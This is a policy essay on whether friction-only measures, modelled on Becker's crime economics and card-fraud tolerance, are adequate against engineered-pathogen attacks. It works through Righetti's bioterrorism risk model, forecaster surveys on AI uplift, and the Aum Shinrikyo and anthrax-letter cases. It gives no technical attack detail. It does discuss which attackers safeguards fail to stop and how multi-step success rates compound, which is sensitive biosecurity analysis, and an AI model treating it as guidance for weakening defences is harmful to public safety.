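# Friction-only policy and near-zero tolerance for engineered-pathogen and infrastructure attacks

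## What is a friction-only policy, and why does it tolerate some successes?

A friction-only policy makes harmful acts harder, slower, costlier or riskier to commit, but doesn't try to prevent all of them. Friction is any obstacle that does this, such as a fee, a waiting period, a skill that takes years to learn, or the prospect of arrest. People who set policy this way expect some attempts to succeed, and they accept the damage because stopping the last few would cost more than it saved. Most societies treat shoplifting, tax evasion and card fraud roughly like this, whether or not anyone says so.

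The approach becomes contentious when the harm could be enormous. An engineered pathogen, meaning a disease-causing organism that someone has deliberately made or altered, could start a pandemic. An attack on infrastructure could cut off power or water to a whole region. Some people favour near-zero tolerance for these dangers. They want to make a catastrophic success (an attack that causes mass casualties or comparable damage) as unlikely as possible, even past the point where an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify stopping. This aim does not assume that the chance can be reduced to zero. The dispute is over whether reasoning that works for card fraud also works for harms this large.

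### Friction and its neighbours

Legal scholars use "friction" to mean deliberate obstacles. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) call for rules that would add friction to digital networks. One of their simplest examples is a delay before a social media post appears, which slows the post but doesn't block it as outright denial would.

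Detection can be either friction or resilience. The prospect of being caught discourages people beforehand, so it counts as friction. Noticing an outbreak after it has begun doesn't make the attack harder to carry out, so it belongs to resilience, the capacity to detect, contain and recover from an attack that has succeeded. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, proposes delaying the development and misuse of agents that could cause pandemics while building systems that reliably detect threats and prevent nearly all infections. Only the delay is friction, so a friction-only policy would leave out the systems for detection and defence.

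*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for AI. Most existing strategies try to influence which systems companies develop and how those systems spread. The paper urges complementing these strategies with adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

How much friction an act should meet is a matter of degree, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, has set out a ladder for it. He starts from the observation, which he credits to the essayist Scott Alexander, that small inconveniences change behaviour far more than people expect. His seven levels, numbered from zero, run as follows:

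- Level 0: automatic, the default, required or heavily subsidised.
- Level 1: legal, advertised everywhere, with minimal obstacles.
- Level 2: available and mostly safe to get, but annoying.
- Level 3: illegal or tricky, with some risk of legal trouble or lost status.
- Level 4: illegal, and the authorities will try to stop you or ruin your life. His examples are rape and murder.
- Level 5: "We will move the world to stop you." His examples are terrorism and nuclear weapons.
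- Level 6: physically impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

Legal status only partly determines an activity's level. Building a house can be legal on paper and still be at level 3 if the permit process is bad enough. His main example is sports gambling, which America recently moved from level 2 to level 1. Participation rose sharply, and he thinks the evidence now shows the move was a mistake. He would like to return it to level 2 but no higher, and he says it is fine if people who want to get around the rules keep doing so. This deliberate tolerance of evasion makes it a typical friction-only policy.

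Mowshowitz places terrorism and nuclear weapons at level 5, one step below the physically impossible. Governments do everything they can to stop acts at this level, but they cannot promise that nobody will succeed. He also argues that fully defending yourself against a determined thief or assassin costs far too much, so it is better to impose enough friction that "they don't bother". This works only on enemies whom friction can deter. In the same essay, he worries that more capable AI could make acts at levels 3, 4 and 5 easy, which he would call a crisis for some of them.

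### Does anyone defend it for pathogens?

Hardly anyone seems to support a friction-only policy for engineered pathogens. Even the people who argue against tight controls on AI all want something else alongside friction. The policy is a pure case, useful for seeing what friction can and cannot do by itself.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan come fairly close to a friction-only policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands, because it relies on a single chokepoint and a cheaper way of training models could defeat it. For biological attacks, they prefer to target the later steps an attacker would still have to complete, through better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of access to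 dangerous materials, and trusted experts who probe these defences for gaps. They call all of this resilience, though the first two measures are friction in the terms used above, since they work before an attack succeeds. But they also ask government for early warning systems and for money to strengthen defences across society, and they never argue that the attacks that got through would be tolerable.

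Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* also considers bioweapons and emphasises "adaptation buffers", periods in which society can prepare before a new capability becomes common. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* makes the fraud comparison, predicting that policy on AI misuse will look more like "cybersecurity or fraud prevention" than like a nonproliferation regime. Its recommendations still include monitoring and resilient defences.

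Security institutions are even further from a friction-only policy. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the research organisation RAND has proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attack, combining limits on access to information and materials with active detection and public health preparedness. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center finds that the traditional tools of deterrence by denial and by punishment are "increasingly insufficient" for biology.

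### Becker's model

In 1968, long before the debate about AI, the economist Gary Becker published an exact form of the argument for leaving some crime unprevented. In *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974), he asks how much a society should spend on enforcing its laws, then restates the question in a way he admits is stranger: "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished?"

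He begins with the offender, whom he treats like anyone else choosing how to spend time. A person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by doing something else. Write Y for the gain from the offence (money plus any satisfaction), f for the punishment converted into money, p for the probability of conviction, and U for how much the person values a given sum. The expected utility is then

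EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. Suppose someone indifferent to risk could gain $1,000 from an offence but faces a 10% chance of a penalty worth $8,000. The offence is worth $200 to him on average, so he commits it unless honest work in the same hours would pay better. If the chance of conviction rises to 15%, he would lose $200 on average, so he doesn't commit it. Other kinds of friction fit the same model. A delay or an expensive piece of equipment reduces Y, and a better-paid legal job raises the value of the alternative.

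Then comes society's side. Let O be the number of offences. Becker adds up three losses:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

D is the harm that offences do, minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the social cost of punishment. In that term, b is about zero for fines, because the money only changes hands, and above one for prison, because prison takes the offender's time and the public pays for guards and buildings. The best policy makes L as small as possible. Enforcement should therefore increase until preventing one more offence would cost as much as it saved, and at that point some offences normally remain. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, calls these remaining offences the "optimal amount of crime".

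The tolerance in Becker's model comes entirely from the cost of enforcement. Becker shows that if catching and punishing people were free, and every offence did more harm than it brought gain, the best number of offences would be zero. The number tolerated also falls as the harm grows, because a more damaging offence justifies more enforcement. He checked this against American figures for 1960. Courts convicted someone for about 58% of known murders and about 11% of known larcenies, and the average time served in state prisons before first release was 121 months for murder and 20 for larceny. Since tolerance in the model depends on harm, a defender of near-zero tolerance could accept the model and claim only that the harm from pandemics is enormous.

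Carr-Hill and Stern show in *Theory and estimation in models of crime and its social control* that Becker's model has no finite best solution when punishment costs nothing, as he assumes of fines. They suggest that explaining the penalties courts actually impose requires an idea of retribution. This is a serious flaw in a theory of sentencing, but it does less to weaken the simpler point that prevention has a cost and that the cost should be counted.

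### The fraud example

Suppose a payments company faces 1,000 fraud attempts a year, 10% of them succeed, and each success costs the company $10,000. A first measure would halve the successes for $200,000. A second would stop the rest for another $600,000.

| | Successes | Fraud losses | Spending on prevention | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 100 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
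| First measure | 50 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Both measures | 0 | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |

The first measure costs $200,000 and saves $500,000, so it pays for itself. The second also saves $500,000 but costs $600,000, so the company does better to let 50 frauds a year go through. If each fraud cost the company more than $12,000, the second measure would be worth buying, and the best number of successful frauds would drop from 50 to zero.

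Real companies reason this way, and the payments writer Patrick McKenzie explains why in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*. Criminals who use stolen card details cost the world roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year, and he says that government and the financial industry have knowingly left this possible. Much of the burden of stopping it would fall on honest customers. Every extra field on a checkout form loses some sales. A shop that insisted on meeting customers in person before each purchase would suffer very little fraud, but it would lose every customer who lived too far away. Merchants therefore add friction up to a point and treat the remaining losses as a business expense, like rent.

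McKenzie thinks the same argument means society should accept some benefits fraud and tax cheating. He does not extend it to violence.

### When tolerating successes makes sense

The calculations in the table come out as they do because of certain features of card fraud. Neither Becker nor McKenzie lists these features as conditions, but we can infer five that another harm would have to meet for the same calculations to guide policy on it. Each loss must be small, and someone must be able to compensate for it. One success must not lead to others. Offenders must make fewer attempts when attempts become less worthwhile, and the events must be frequent enough to learn from.

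Whether a loss counts as small depends on who bears it. McKenzie notes that sellers of software or streaming, with margins often above 90%, tolerate far more fraud than sellers of game consoles, because a stolen subscription costs them almost nothing. In these cases, the merchant both chooses the level of risk and bears the loss. When others bear the loss, as with identity theft, he sees room for regulation, since companies can then "spend other people's risk budgets". A pandemic is an extreme case, because nearly everyone who would suffer from one had no say in how much friction there was to prevent it.

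Card fraud is bearable for its victims because they are compensated. American rules cap the cardholder's loss at $50, card issuers almost always waive even that, and a chain of contracts usually passes the loss to the merchant. Becker's preference for fines rests on the same idea, since an ideal fine compensates for the harm. But he writes that there is "obvious merit" in the objection that no sum could compensate for murder or rape, and he treats it as one case of a wider rule that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay. That rule applies to a pandemic, because no attacker could pay for the harm and insurance could not bring back the dead.

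The third condition, which the table assumes without stating, is that the offenses are independent. Fifty frauds do fifty times as much harm as one only if they are separate events, and when Becker adds up the cost of punishment he specifies "a fairly large number of independent offenses". A contagious pathogen breaks this assumption because each infected person can infect others. Ordinary crimes can break it too, but more slowly. Mowshowitz argues that authorities can get away with lax enforcement for longer than he would have guessed, until people adjust to what they can get away with and norms shift, first slowly and then quickly. Tolerated successes that each seem to do little harm can therefore weaken the restraint that kept their number low.

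If offenders ignore effort and risk, friction can still defeat the incompetent, but it no longer discourages anyone. Whether people who would attempt mass killing weigh these at all is an empirical question. In Becker's model, when punishment burdens society and offenders respond less to punishment, the optimal number of offences rises because each unit of punishment prevents less. That is a humane conclusion about impulsive offenders, whom heavy sentences would hurt without deterring. For a group bent on mass murder, it would mean accepting more attacks because the attackers are fanatical. The natural way to avoid that result is to spend on measures that do not depend on the attacker's choices, which goes beyond deterrence.

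Frequency matters because nobody knows the right amount of friction in advance. A merchant can add a check, watch both fraud and sales for a month, and remove it if necessary. Biological attacks are so rare that they provide almost no such record, and nobody can tune a policy to their rate without being able to explain why it is so low. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose participants found that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". One participant could name only one apocalyptic group that had used a biological weapon successfully, the Rajneeshee movement in Oregon in 1984.

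People draw opposite lessons from that gap. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, because there is no clear evidence yet that the harm will occur, or occur in the form predicted. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, is sympathetic to light controls but makes an exception for open-weight models, AI models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it, so if it gave real help towards a catastrophe, waiting to observe misuse "may be too late". The exception seems right to me as far as it goes, because trial and error works only when the errors are survivable and the policy can be reversed.

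### Two meanings of "accept"

Much of the argument depends on the word "accept", which people use in two ways. A merchant accepts fraud as it occurs. Frauds happen every week, and the company budgets for them and carries on after each one. Someone who boards an aeroplane accepts a small chance of a crash, but airlines don't treat a crash as a normal expense. Investigators look for the cause, and the industry changes its practice. Regulators who set numerical limits on the risk from hazardous technology accept risk in advance, in this second sense.

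Buchanan and colleagues report that participants at Livermore concluded that "we will need to learn to accept some bio-insecurities" and manage risks that nobody can eliminate. The same summary calls for timely detection and attribution, rapid medical treatments and a layered defence, which suggests that the participants did not regard successful attacks as routine. The Effective Altruism Forum post also speaks of accepting "some level of misuse risk" in exchange for resilience and less concentrated power. Its writer calls this a possibly valid argument that would "sound insane to many", and part of the reason may be that listeners take accepting risk to mean treating successful attacks as routine.

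Averages can hide which meaning is intended. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that open-weight models past some level of capability might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He still thinks the benefits are larger, because open models would reduce greater dangers later on, especially the danger of people losing control of AI, though he would not actively campaign for release. His argument weighs one risk against another and does not rely on friction. The figure could describe 100,000 deaths every year, or a 1% chance each year of ten million deaths. Someone might accept the second in advance and find the first intolerable, or the reverse.

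It is also easy to confuse a low number of successes with a low chance of even one. If n people each make an independent attempt that succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is np, while the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If friction cuts the success rate in the earlier example of 1,000 fraud attempts from 10% to 0.1%, the expected number of successes falls from 100 to one, which would be a very good result for a fraud department. But the chance of at least one success falls only from near certainty to 63%. Bringing that chance down to 1% would take a success rate of about one in 100,000 per attempt.

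Attempts at mass killing are far rarer than attempts at fraud, but even with few attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds can still be much higher than the chance that any particular one does. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each also give one expected success, and a 65% chance of at least one.

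## How many successes could friction leave, and at what cost in lives?

No deliberate epidemic has happened yet, so every figure for what friction would leave comes from a model or a survey. The usual starting point is a formula for the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = N × p × H.

Expected harm per year is N × p × H, where N is the number of attempts per year, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and H is the average harm of a success. Two attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, give 2,000 expected deaths a year. Friction lowers N by deterring people, and it lowers p by defeating some of those who try anyway. It does not change H, since an epidemic spreads just as fast however hard it was to start.

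*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) splits p into the stages of an attack and multiplies the chances of getting through each one. The product is exact only if each chance assumes that the attacker has completed all the earlier stages. For biological attacks, the paper works out only p and gives no values for N or H, so it cannot estimate the number of deaths.

### Righetti's model

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the AI governance non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate every term for one kind of attack, in which a lone person or very small group makes and releases a virus, starting an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He leaves out states, better-resourced groups and weapons such as anthrax, so his figures cover only part of the risk from biological attack.

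His model multiplies six numbers:

deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered, and O is the share of those who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as supplier screening and police attention. R is the share of that group who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. The product of the first five is the annual chance of an epidemic, which corresponds to N × p, and D corresponds to H.

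Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and for everyone else. In the table, a figure after an arrow is his estimate for a future in which AI has become much more helpful to attackers. The bottom row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
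|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: could also overcome outside obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

(Righetti's tables label O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but he uses it as a success rate. His summary also gives 33% where the main tables have 26%.)

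The bottom row adds up to about 0.8 attacks per century today. Righetti puts E, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, at 20%, which implies a 0.16% annual chance of an epidemic. His simulation gives 0.15%.

### The evidence for each number

The evidence is best for A and D, the two ends of the chain. Righetti estimates A by scaling American records of degrees awarded up to the world. For D, he uses an average of 2.5 million deaths, based on the history of natural epidemics. Most of the estimates he compares fall between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so even this well-documented number depends heavily on very rare events.

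For L, Righetti could find no public experiment on how well non-experts do in a laboratory, and the specialists he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought that most novices could manage. In an earlier study, twelve experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices at most 5%. Righetti also had to guess how long people would keep trying. He used terrorism cases and a survey, then checked his guess against data on diets and gym memberships. He thinks that about a third of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work would still be trying after three months, and 8% after a year.

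He estimates O from how often comparable plots succeed. Terrorists succeeded in 263 of 581 recorded attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured or killed the target, but 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. He raises the estimate because anyone who had already succeeded in the laboratory would probably be unusually capable.

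R may be the hardest to estimate. One of Righetti's methods counts past cases in which someone with a STEM degree might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He finds about two in 30 years, or 0.01 per million people per year. Another method assumes that such attempts are about as common as publicly known plots by Americans against their presidents, which gives 0.1. Survey answers for biology PhDs went as high as 100 per million, though Righetti suspects that some people misread the question. Public records may also miss a lot. They list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, while some of his interviewees strongly believed that more than ten people a year intend one.

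He calculates E by multiplying three guesses (40%, 50% and 80%), which gives 16%, and rounds it to 20%. He withholds most of the reasoning because it is sensitive. The specialists and forecasters he surveyed split into two camps on a similar question, and he gives their answers little weight.

### What AI might change

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI weakened two of these barriers. His first threshold is a randomised trial finding that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. His second is an average score of 7 out of 9 for AI-assisted attack plans, given by judges appointed by the American national security community. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. Both results are hypothetical, and he assumes that nobody adds safeguards in response.

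If AI crossed both thresholds, the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The chance of an epidemic rises by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because biology PhDs, whom he considers the most likely to try, gain the least from AI. In the table above, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of attacks today. With AI, STEM graduates would account for about 60%.

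Righetti also assumes that people become more willing to try something once it is easier, so he doubles R for everyone without a biology doctorate. This matters because the terms multiply. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success of STEM graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise. A third scenario, in which AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses, gives an annual chance of 1.3% and 52,000 deaths.

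All of these figures have wide ranges. Righetti's 90% interval for the annual chance is 0.02% to 1.4% today and 0.15% to about 13% with AI. The interval for annual deaths is 146 to 35,000 today and 1,200 to 305,000 with AI.

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to run the model with their own numbers. Their combined median was somewhat lower than his estimates, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and annual deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. For the six experts alone, the chance rose from 0.2% to 0.6% and deaths from 5,000 to 7,000. All eleven had read a draft with Righetti's estimates before giving their own, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

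### Why the death totals look too small

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, and the same calculation with AI gives about 26,000. Righetti's figures are lower, at 2,000 and 14,000, because they are medians, while the 2.5 million is a mean. He ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a random value for every term from its range, and reported the median result. A few enormous epidemics pull the mean death toll well above the median. If deaths per epidemic follow the skewed curve he uses, the median epidemic kills about a million people.

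He gave his reviewers a simpler case that shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. Nine times in ten it kills 100,000 or fewer. But the mean is about 1.05 million, and the 10 million case supplies roughly 96% of it. (Righetti's own text gives 1.4 million, which appears to be a slip.)

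So the 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, although Righetti calls them expected deaths, a term that ordinarily refers to the mean. Fitting a lognormal curve, the skewed shape he mostly assumes, to his interval for today gives a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year. With AI, the mean is between 60,000 and 80,000, depending on whether the curve is centred on his median or on the middle of his interval. These rough figures suggest that the average loss his model implies is several times larger than his headline totals.

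The difference affects how much a society should spend on prevention. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, a US government figure, so the 12,000 extra deaths a year in the AI scenario come to roughly $100 billion. In Becker's terms, a society should be willing to spend up to that much each year on friction that returns the risk to today's level, or several times as much if the estimate uses means instead of medians. Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction" and has to compete with other public health priorities. He compares the safeguards he favours to compulsory seat belts, which made cars safer without banning them.

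### What other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). It asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and the median expert put the chance at 0.3%. That is twice Righetti's baseline despite a death threshold ten times higher, but the question also covers laboratory accidents and attackers of every kind.

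The experts then considered what AI might do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives their median answers:

- With no assumption about AI: 0.3% a year.
- If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems: 1.5%.
- If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus: 1.25%.
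- The same, but with AI companies preventing users from getting round their models' restrictions, and with laws requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders: 0.4%.

The safeguards in the last case are friction, so that case comes closest to a direct estimate of the risk friction would leave. The safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk, but the remaining risk would still be a third higher than the baseline.

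The 1.5% estimate assumed that AI could match the virologists. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. On a literal reading, the experts should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was again 0.3%, this time for an outbreak that killed 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. It fell to 0.2% when participants learned that AI models from mid-2025 had given novices no measurable help in a laboratory trial. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would be 0.7%.

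Other estimates from 2026 are harder to compare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities with efforts to reduce the risk, and more than 20% without them. The survey covered more than biology, and it defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so an attack could qualify without killing anyone. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives verbal ratings instead of a single estimate. It rates AI-assisted planning as likely to raise two of its three parameters for the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, with a realistic possibility that it raises the third.

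### From one year to thirty

Even a 1% annual chance of an epidemic adds up over the decades a policy lasts. If the chance is the same every year, r, and the years are independent, the earlier formula gives a 1 − (1 − r)³⁰ chance of at least one epidemic over 30 years. The table applies this to Righetti's figures, then shows the result if added friction cuts the figure for the AI scenario by half or by nine-tenths.

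| | Annual chance | Chance of at least one epidemic in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.15% | about 4% |
| With AI, no new safeguards | 1.05% | about 27% |
| With AI, friction halves the rate | 0.525% | about 15% |
| With AI, friction cuts the rate by 90% | 0.105% | about 3% |

Friction here proportionally reduces the rate of epidemics without making each one less deadly. Halving the rate doubles the average wait for an epidemic from about 95 years to about 190. For this kind of attack, "a few successes" means a few epidemics, each killing at least 10,000 people and 2.5 million on average.

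Cutting the rate by 90% would bring the 30-year risk slightly below today's. Reducing that risk to 1% would require an annual chance of about 0.03%, which means stopping around 97% of the epidemics that would otherwise occur. The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey fall well short of that. They leave a risk of 0.4% a year, or about 11% over 30 years, though the survey defines the event differently.

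The assumption that years are alike and independent is probably false. AI is changing quickly, and the defences against it may be too. Terrorist attacks also tend to cluster. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and that publicity about one attack could inspire others. For a given average rate, clustering makes at least one epidemic less likely but makes it more likely that several happen close together, when hospitals and governments would be least able to cope.

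### How far to trust the numbers

The historical record does little to settle which figure is right. The world would have a 96% chance of going 30 years without a deliberate epidemic if the true annual chance were 0.15%, and a 73% chance if it were 1.05%. Thirty years without one are therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, and they are a poor guide to a future in which the necessary skills are easier to acquire.

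Forecasters have to fill that gap with judgement, and they have judged poorly on the questions that have since been settled. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test. Then, as Parry and colleagues report, they overestimated how much AI would help in practice. Their median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the trial's main tasks, but about 5% did. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate. Since the forecasters underestimated the danger in the first case and overestimated it in the second, it isn't obvious whether their estimates of epidemics are too high or too low.

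Individual forecasts also vary more than the medians, which fall between 0.1% and 0.3% a year. In the later survey, the middle half of first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The sources are not independent either, because Righetti co-authored the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study and used its answers in his model. Groups can also disagree widely about the most extreme outcomes. In an earlier forecasting tournament, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%.

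The structure of the model could also bias the result. Righetti warned his reviewers that multiplying estimates for many stages tends to give numbers that are too low, because people forget that anyone who gets through one hard stage is more likely to get through the next. Uncertainty also grows in later stages, with his reviewers' ranges covering about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

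Comparisons between scenarios may be somewhat more reliable than estimates of absolute risk, since an error in R, for example, affects the figures with and without AI in much the same way. Righetti estimates that AI multiplies the risk by seven, his reviewers estimate six, and the 2025 survey gives about five. These ratios help a government choose between safeguards, but whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept depends on its absolute level. Across Righetti's 90% interval for the AI scenario, the chance of an epidemic within 30 years ranges from about 4% to about 98%.

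## Does friction stop the people who would try?

Friction can dissuade some people from trying, because of the effort or the risk of arrest, which lowers N, the number of attempts. It can also defeat some who do try but lack the skill, money or time to finish. This incapacity lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

In Becker's model, fear of punishment deters would-be offenders. Someone planning mass murder may not fear punishment, and may even expect to die. Friction can still stop such a person if they lack the skill or means to overcome it.

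Poor odds can also dissuade. Suppose an attacker values success at G, needs money and effort worth k, and faces a chance c of a punishment worth f. In the spirit of Becker's model, he tries if

pG > k + cf.

If an attacker doesn't care about punishment, f is zero and the condition becomes pG > k. A low chance of success can still deter him, but only if he knows how low it is. An attacker who overrates his ability will go ahead, so his lack of ability has to stop him.

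When obstacles both dissuade and defeat attackers, the two effects multiply. If obstacles dissuade half of the potential attackers and defeat 90% of the rest, 5% of the original group succeed. If nobody can be dissuaded, 10% succeed. The 5% figure is probably too low, because the people who give up early are likely to be less determined and less able, and those who carry on will fail less often than the average potential attacker would.

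Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, explains why incapacity is so effective against unskilled people. Building a biological weapon takes many steps, and every one has to work. With seven steps and a 50% chance at each, fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Making one step certain only doubles that, to about 1.6%, but raising all seven to 70% multiplies it by ten, to about 8%. A tool that helps a little with every step can therefore raise the odds far more than one that fully solves a single step. The arithmetic somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, since a patient attacker can repeat a failed step and, as Righetti warned, the steps are not independent.

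### Individuals, groups and states

How much each effect matters depends on who the attacker is. RAND (2026) assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each stage of preparing an attack at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reprints the main conclusions. Individuals with few resources might fail when they need to get information or materials. Well-resourced groups, especially states, might be unaffected by controls on these, so defenders have to deter them by making them expect to lose more and gain less from an attack.

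Lack of ability is the main barrier for individuals, but states are deterred mainly by the consequences they would face. A government can hire the experts and build the laboratories it needs, but it risks losing its country to retaliation, and a contagious pathogen could spread to its own people.

The risk of identification and retaliation counts as friction, and it can deter a state. But the state's expected payoff from an attack depends partly on how well the target could contain an outbreak, which is a matter of resilience. The Belfer Center calls its whole strategy "deterrence by resilience". A friction-only policy would give up this way of influencing states, the attackers that access controls are least likely to stop. The participants at Livermore also wanted deterrence to vary with the attacker, and Buchanan and colleagues report a call for strategies tailored to particular actors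 and modes of attack.

RAND's conclusions are careful judgements about what attackers "might" do, and too few attacks have occurred to test them properly. They also leave open the difficult case of a group with enough money to get past many obstacles and enough commitment to ignore punishment.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, attempted biological attacks despite the threat of punishment, but failed because it lacked the ability to carry them out. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a brief secondary summary, puts the cult's wealth at $1 billion and says that its scientists, some with doctorates, still could not successfully deploy anthrax or botulinum toxin.

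In 1995 the cult killed people with a chemical weapon instead, releasing sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts the toll at 14 dead and 50 severely injured, and says the attack could have killed hundreds, potentially thousands, if the release had gone as planned. So the cult's incompetence limited the damage twice, first in its biological programme and then in the sarin attack.

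Aum's case also shows that friction can divert attackers instead of stopping them. This may still be very valuable, because a chemical cannot spread from one victim to the next. An attacker who gives up on a contagious pathogen and turns to a chemical can still kill people, but he is much less dangerous. Friction does not make an epidemic any milder, but it can lower H by pushing attackers towards less harmful kinds of attack.

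The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The National Research Council later reviewed the scientific evidence and found that it could not by itself establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one person with few resources of his own, but he already had the training and access that most people lack. Friction that limits access does little to stop someone whose job already provides it.

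These two cases complicate RAND's division between individuals and states, because specialised skill and access mattered more in them than the size of the organisation or its budget. Aum failed with biology despite its money, and the FBI's suspect was skilled enough not to need an organisation.

The Rajneeshee attack of 1984, which came up at Livermore as the rare success by a religious group, had a more modest aim. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, the group deliberately contaminated food at ten Oregon restaurants to incapacitate people. People fell ill, but the attack was nowhere near catastrophic. None of the three cases involved a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, so the record is better evidence of how hard it is to kill many people with biology than of how a contagious attack would go. The record is also incomplete, because failed attempts may never become public.

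### Why are attacks so rare?

The usual explanation is that few people have both the wish to commit mass murder and the skill to do it with a pathogen. David Manheim, the founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "They're busy." The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, and hardly any of the graduates attack anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also says that having the skill doesn't necessarily make someone want to use it.

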